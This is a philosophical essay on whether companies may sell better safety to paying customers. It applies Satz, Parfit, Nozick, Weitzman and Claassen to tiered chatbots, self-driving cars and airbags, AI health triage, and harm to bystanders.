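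In *Noxious Markets*, Satz looks for four warning signs in a market: people who know too little or have no say, people who are desperate, extreme harm to individuals, and harm to a society's ability to treat its members as equals. The chatbot shows at least three, since free users don't know how many emergencies it misses, people in crisis can't easily shop around, and a missed emergency can kill. Satz would fit the remedy to the problem, so the company might have to publish its failure rates or meet a higher minimum standard before a ban on the paid version was considered.

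### A floor, or the same safety for everyone?

Satz tests this account on the *Titanic*, describing passengers who could buy tickets with or without a guaranteed place in a lifeboat. This simplifies the history, because no ticket guaranteed a place. But the lifeboats could hold only about half the people aboard, and about 62 per cent of first-class passengers survived, compared with 25 per cent in third class.

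Even if every passenger had understood the danger and could have afforded a place in a lifeboat, Satz sees reasons not to let people give theirs up. Employers could make their staff travel on the cheapest tickets, and somebody would have to push people without places out of the boats. Guaranteeing everyone a place would solve both problems, even if first-class passengers had better boats.

The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Satz quotes, objected to the inequality itself. He would have let poor people sail on a cheap ship without lifeboats, but if some passengers could afford lifeboats and others couldn't, "they should not travel on the same ship". Applied to chatbots, his rule would stop one company from selling both a safer and a less safe product but let two companies sell one each, so poor users would be no safer. The rule makes more sense if the company could give poor users the better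 safeguard for almost nothing, since withholding it would then be like leaving passengers behind when the lifeboat has empty seats.

Equal safety also makes the people in charge share the danger. Satz cites the philosopher Jonathan Wolff on John Adams's finding that passenger deaths rose at first when seat belts became compulsory for drivers only. The drivers felt safer and took more risks. Researchers still dispute how strongly drivers react this way, but the same reasoning could apply to AI companies. Their managers probably use the best version of their own chatbot, so they rarely see the free version's mistakes. Requiring them to use the free version would cost very little.

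### The case for letting people buy

Banning the paid version would be the simplest way to make the company's customers equal. The chatbot would then miss an extra 100 of every 1,000 emergencies among former subscribers, and free users would be no safer. If inequality is bad in itself, the ban must still be good in at least one way, because it removes an inequality. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) describes the levelling-down objection to this view, which is that it also implies there would be something good about blinding everyone who can see.

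Hausman (2014) replies that egalitarians value other things besides equality, so they needn't think levelling down is ever good overall. This doesn't fully answer Parfit, who objects that blinding people would not be good in any way.

Egalitarians can avoid the objection by complaining about how the inequality arose. A company that could easily protect everyone but protects only some treats the rest unfairly, and it can fix this by improving the free version. Parfit also describes people who don't value equality itself but think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose engineers have time to catch either 300 more emergencies among subscribers or 200 more among free users. Someone who gives free users' emergencies twice the weight will help the free users, although counting every emergency equally would favor the subscribers.

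Free users aren't always worse off, though. A rich person having a psychotic episode on the free version is worse off that evening than a healthy but poor subscriber, but perhaps better off over a lifetime. Parfit points out that who counts as worse off often depends on whether we compare people at a given moment or over their whole lives.

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that the state may protect people from force, theft and fraud, but may not force some citizens to help others. On this view, a subscriber who spends $20 a month on a better chatbot has taken nothing from free users, so they have no claim to the same protection. This would rule out both a tax-funded minimum level of protection and a ban on buying more. Few governments go that far, since most tax people to pay for one another's healthcare. But Nozick's view does explain why buying a better chatbot doesn't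 seem wrong in the way theft does.

Selling protection can also help people who can't afford it. A review of Sandel from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes his admission that queues aren't always fair, and argues that some of the sales that people call unfair would move money from rich to poor. For example, large banks could pay heavily for early security scans, and that money could be used to pay engineers to repair the software that small banks use.

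### How long everyone else waited for airbags

Early buyers sometimes pay for safety features that later reach everybody. Mercedes-Benz began selling driver's airbags on its expensive S-Class in the early 1980s, and American law required airbags for both front seats of all new cars from September 1997. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, appeared on an S-Class coupé in 1995. Within three years, Mercedes made it standard on the much cheaper A-Class, after Swedish journalists tipped an A-Class over in a swerving test. American rules required it on all new cars from September 2011.

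Both features therefore spread, but they took about 16 years to reach every new American car, and a legal requirement was needed to reach the last of them. When the US road safety regulator issued its stability control rule in 2007, carmakers already planned to fit the system to 71 per cent of their 2011 models. Competition was responsible for most of the spread, but without the rule, many buyers of cheaper cars might have waited longer. A family that always bought 12-year-old cars could not count on having stability control until about 2023.

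Waiting for airbags had one advantage, because later designs were safer. Early airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed American crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children.

AI safeguards could spread much faster than airbags did, because a company can copy software to all its users in a day. Mercedes could justify a delay by the cost of making each airbag, but an AI company can't use that reason to make free users wait years for a safeguard that is cheap to run. Delay may also matter more in computer security. An airbag from 1995 would still help in a crash today, but hackers find new methods, so a defence that reaches a small bank two years late may no longer work.

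### Paying to put someone else in danger

Subscribing to the better chatbot leaves free users no worse off, but a taxi passenger who pays for the car to pass a cyclist more closely endangers the cyclist. In the earlier example, the closer pass cuts the passenger's risk from 2 to 1 in a million and raises the cyclist's from 2 to 5 in a million. Only the passenger has agreed to this exchange. The levelling-down objection doesn't apply here, because banning such purchases would make the cyclist safer.

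Nozick's defence of people who buy protection doesn't clearly cover the sale of protection from AI-caused harm. Claassen (2011) explains in *The Marketization of Security Services* that Nozick would let a protection agency stop outsiders from enforcing their own rights in ways that put its members at risk, provided it compensated the outsiders. So even Nozick, who defended a minimal state, thought that preventing risk could justify restricting people's freedom.

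Everyone who drives puts other people at some risk, and nobody could drive if they needed every pedestrian's consent. The legal theorist George Fletcher proposed a different test in 1972. Under his test, drivers may fairly expose each other to similar risks, but a person deserves compensation for harm from a much greater risk than they impose in return. A cyclist poses hardly any danger to people in a car, so a cyclist hurt by a close pass would deserve compensation.

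A taxi company might reply that its car is still safer for the cyclist than a human driver. The company deserves credit for that improvement, but the passenger's extra payment bought only the change from 2 to 5.

Consent can also come from someone other than the people who bear the risk. Satz discusses a memo by the economist Lawrence Summers proposing that rich countries pay poor ones to take their toxic waste. Both countries might gain on average even if the people living beside the dump became ill. A city that accepts a fee to let a company test delivery robots creates a similar problem for its pedestrians, though an elected council has a better claim to decide for them than a corrupt government does.

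### When there is not enough to go round

Self-protection and harm to others are harder to separate when supply is short. Suppose 12 users of an AI health service are waiting for a nurse, who spends ten minutes with each. In random order, they wait 55 minutes on average. If four subscribers go first, they wait an average of 15 minutes and the other eight wait 75. The subscribers didn't make anybody ill, but the 160 minutes they save in total are added to the others' waits.

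Now suppose the subscriptions pay for a second nurse. Subscribers still go first and wait 5 minutes on average, while non-subscribers wait 35. That is 20 minutes less than with one nurse and no subscriptions, but 10 minutes more than if the two nurses saw everyone in random order. If the service can't afford the second nurse without subscriptions, non-subscribers are better off with the subscriptions. If a small charge on every user would raise the same money, non-subscribers have good reason to complain.

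Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, compared two ways to share out a fixed supply. Equal rations ignore differences in need, while a market gives rich people more than they need and poor people less. In Weitzman's model, the market does better when

*V(need) > B² · p² · V(λ)*

Here *V* is the variance, a measure of how much people differ. *λ* is how much an extra dollar matters to a person, *p* is the market price, and *B* is how strongly the price affects what people buy.

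Suppose half the companies in a town need two more hours of a security specialist's time than average, and half need two fewer. The variance in need is 4. If differences in wealth make companies buy three hours more or less than they need, the variance due to wealth is 9. Because 9 is greater than 4, equal rations work better than selling the time. A higher price increases the variance due to wealth, so a wave of attacks that drives up specialists' fees strengthens the case for rationing.

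Weitzman assumed that whoever distributes a good can't tell who needs it most. An AI health service can often identify those patients, though imperfectly, because it reads their messages. It can then send the nurse to the sickest patient first, which is better than allocating the nurse's time by price or in equal shares.

### When the seller creates the danger

In eighteenth-century England and America, people could pay agents to recover stolen goods for a share of their value. According to Claassen, this encouraged agents to make deals with thieves and split the reward. A customer who paid to get a watch back wasn't pushing danger onto anybody else, but the agent still did wrong.

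A carmaker that charges extra for better brakes also sells protection from a danger its own product creates. That isn't a racket, because every car carries some risk and better brakes cost more to make. But suppose a chatbot company withholds a cheap safeguard from free users to make its subscription more attractive. The danger then exists partly because the company can charge people to escape it. Subscribers have a complaint too, since they are paying for something the company should have given them for free.

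Claassen also warns that security companies can profit from making people more afraid than they need to be. A company that sells protection against voice-cloning scams has a reason to exaggerate how common these scams are. This may also frighten people who can't afford the product.

### People who cannot be customers

The World Health Organization estimated in 2023 that about 1.19 million people die on the world's roads each year. More than half are pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, and 92 per cent of the deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries. Human drivers caused nearly all the crashes, but the figures are a rough guide to who could suffer if self-driving cars put passengers first.

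Children depend on other people's purchases. A nine-year-old uses whatever chatbot a parent chose and, when crossing the road, depends on software that a stranger's carmaker chose. A company that valued lives by income would also give people in poorer countries less protection. Public opinion might not correct this, since players of the Moral Machine tended to spare people of higher status.

These groups can also benefit from AI. Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, and pedestrians don't pay for that protection. A good free chatbot could help most in places with few doctors. But dissatisfied customers can put pressure on a company by switching to a competitor, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit". Bystanders such as cyclists have only "voice", meaning they can complain or vote for stricter rules, and people harmed by a product regulated in another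 country can't vote on those rules.

### Would money settle the complaint?

Kelman's *A Case for In-Kind Transfers* (1986) notes that economists often tell governments to help poor people with cash rather than with particular goods. Suppose a government gives each low-income adult $240 a year, enough for a $20-a-month chatbot. Some will subscribe, and others will spend the money on rent because they need that more. Giving everyone a subscription instead would help the second group less than cash would.

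Governments nevertheless provide many goods directly, above all healthcare and education, according to Currie and Gahvari (2023). Dimand (2003) explains in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* that Tobin supported combining cash payments to the poor with an equal distribution of essential goods outside the market.

Satz points out that paying an adult who never went to school doesn't replace the missing education, which is a reason to provide some goods directly. Similarly, money can't undo the damage from a stroke that a chatbot failed to recognise. Cash in advance is more useful, but people can't spend it sensibly on safety if they don't know how many emergencies the chatbot's free version misses.

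Cash does even less for bystanders. A cyclist with an extra $240 can't use it to make a passing car leave more room. If everyone spends the money on protection that shifts danger onto their neighbours, the government has paid for purchases that offset one another. Subsidies make more sense for protection that also helps people who don't buy it, such as hidden car trackers or repairs to shared software.

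Treating people as equals doesn't always mean giving them equal amounts of a good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes equal moral status, which sets minimum standards for how states treat people, from a duty to reduce inequality in what people have. A company can give subscribers a better chatbot without treating free users as lesser people, provided the free version is decent. But a car programmed to weigh its passenger's life three times as heavily as a cyclist's treats the cyclist as less important, even if the road is very safe. Equal standing therefore requires a good minimum for everyone and equal weight for the risks that people impose on others, but not identical protection.

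That minimum could be hard to maintain if influential people don't depend on it. Claassen describes residents of gated communities who pay for private guards and then ask for tax deductions, which would leave less money for the police who protect everyone else. Satz cites a similar worry from Susanna Loeb's research on school funding. If rich districts can raise unlimited money for their own schools, they may stop voting for the state grants that poorer districts need.
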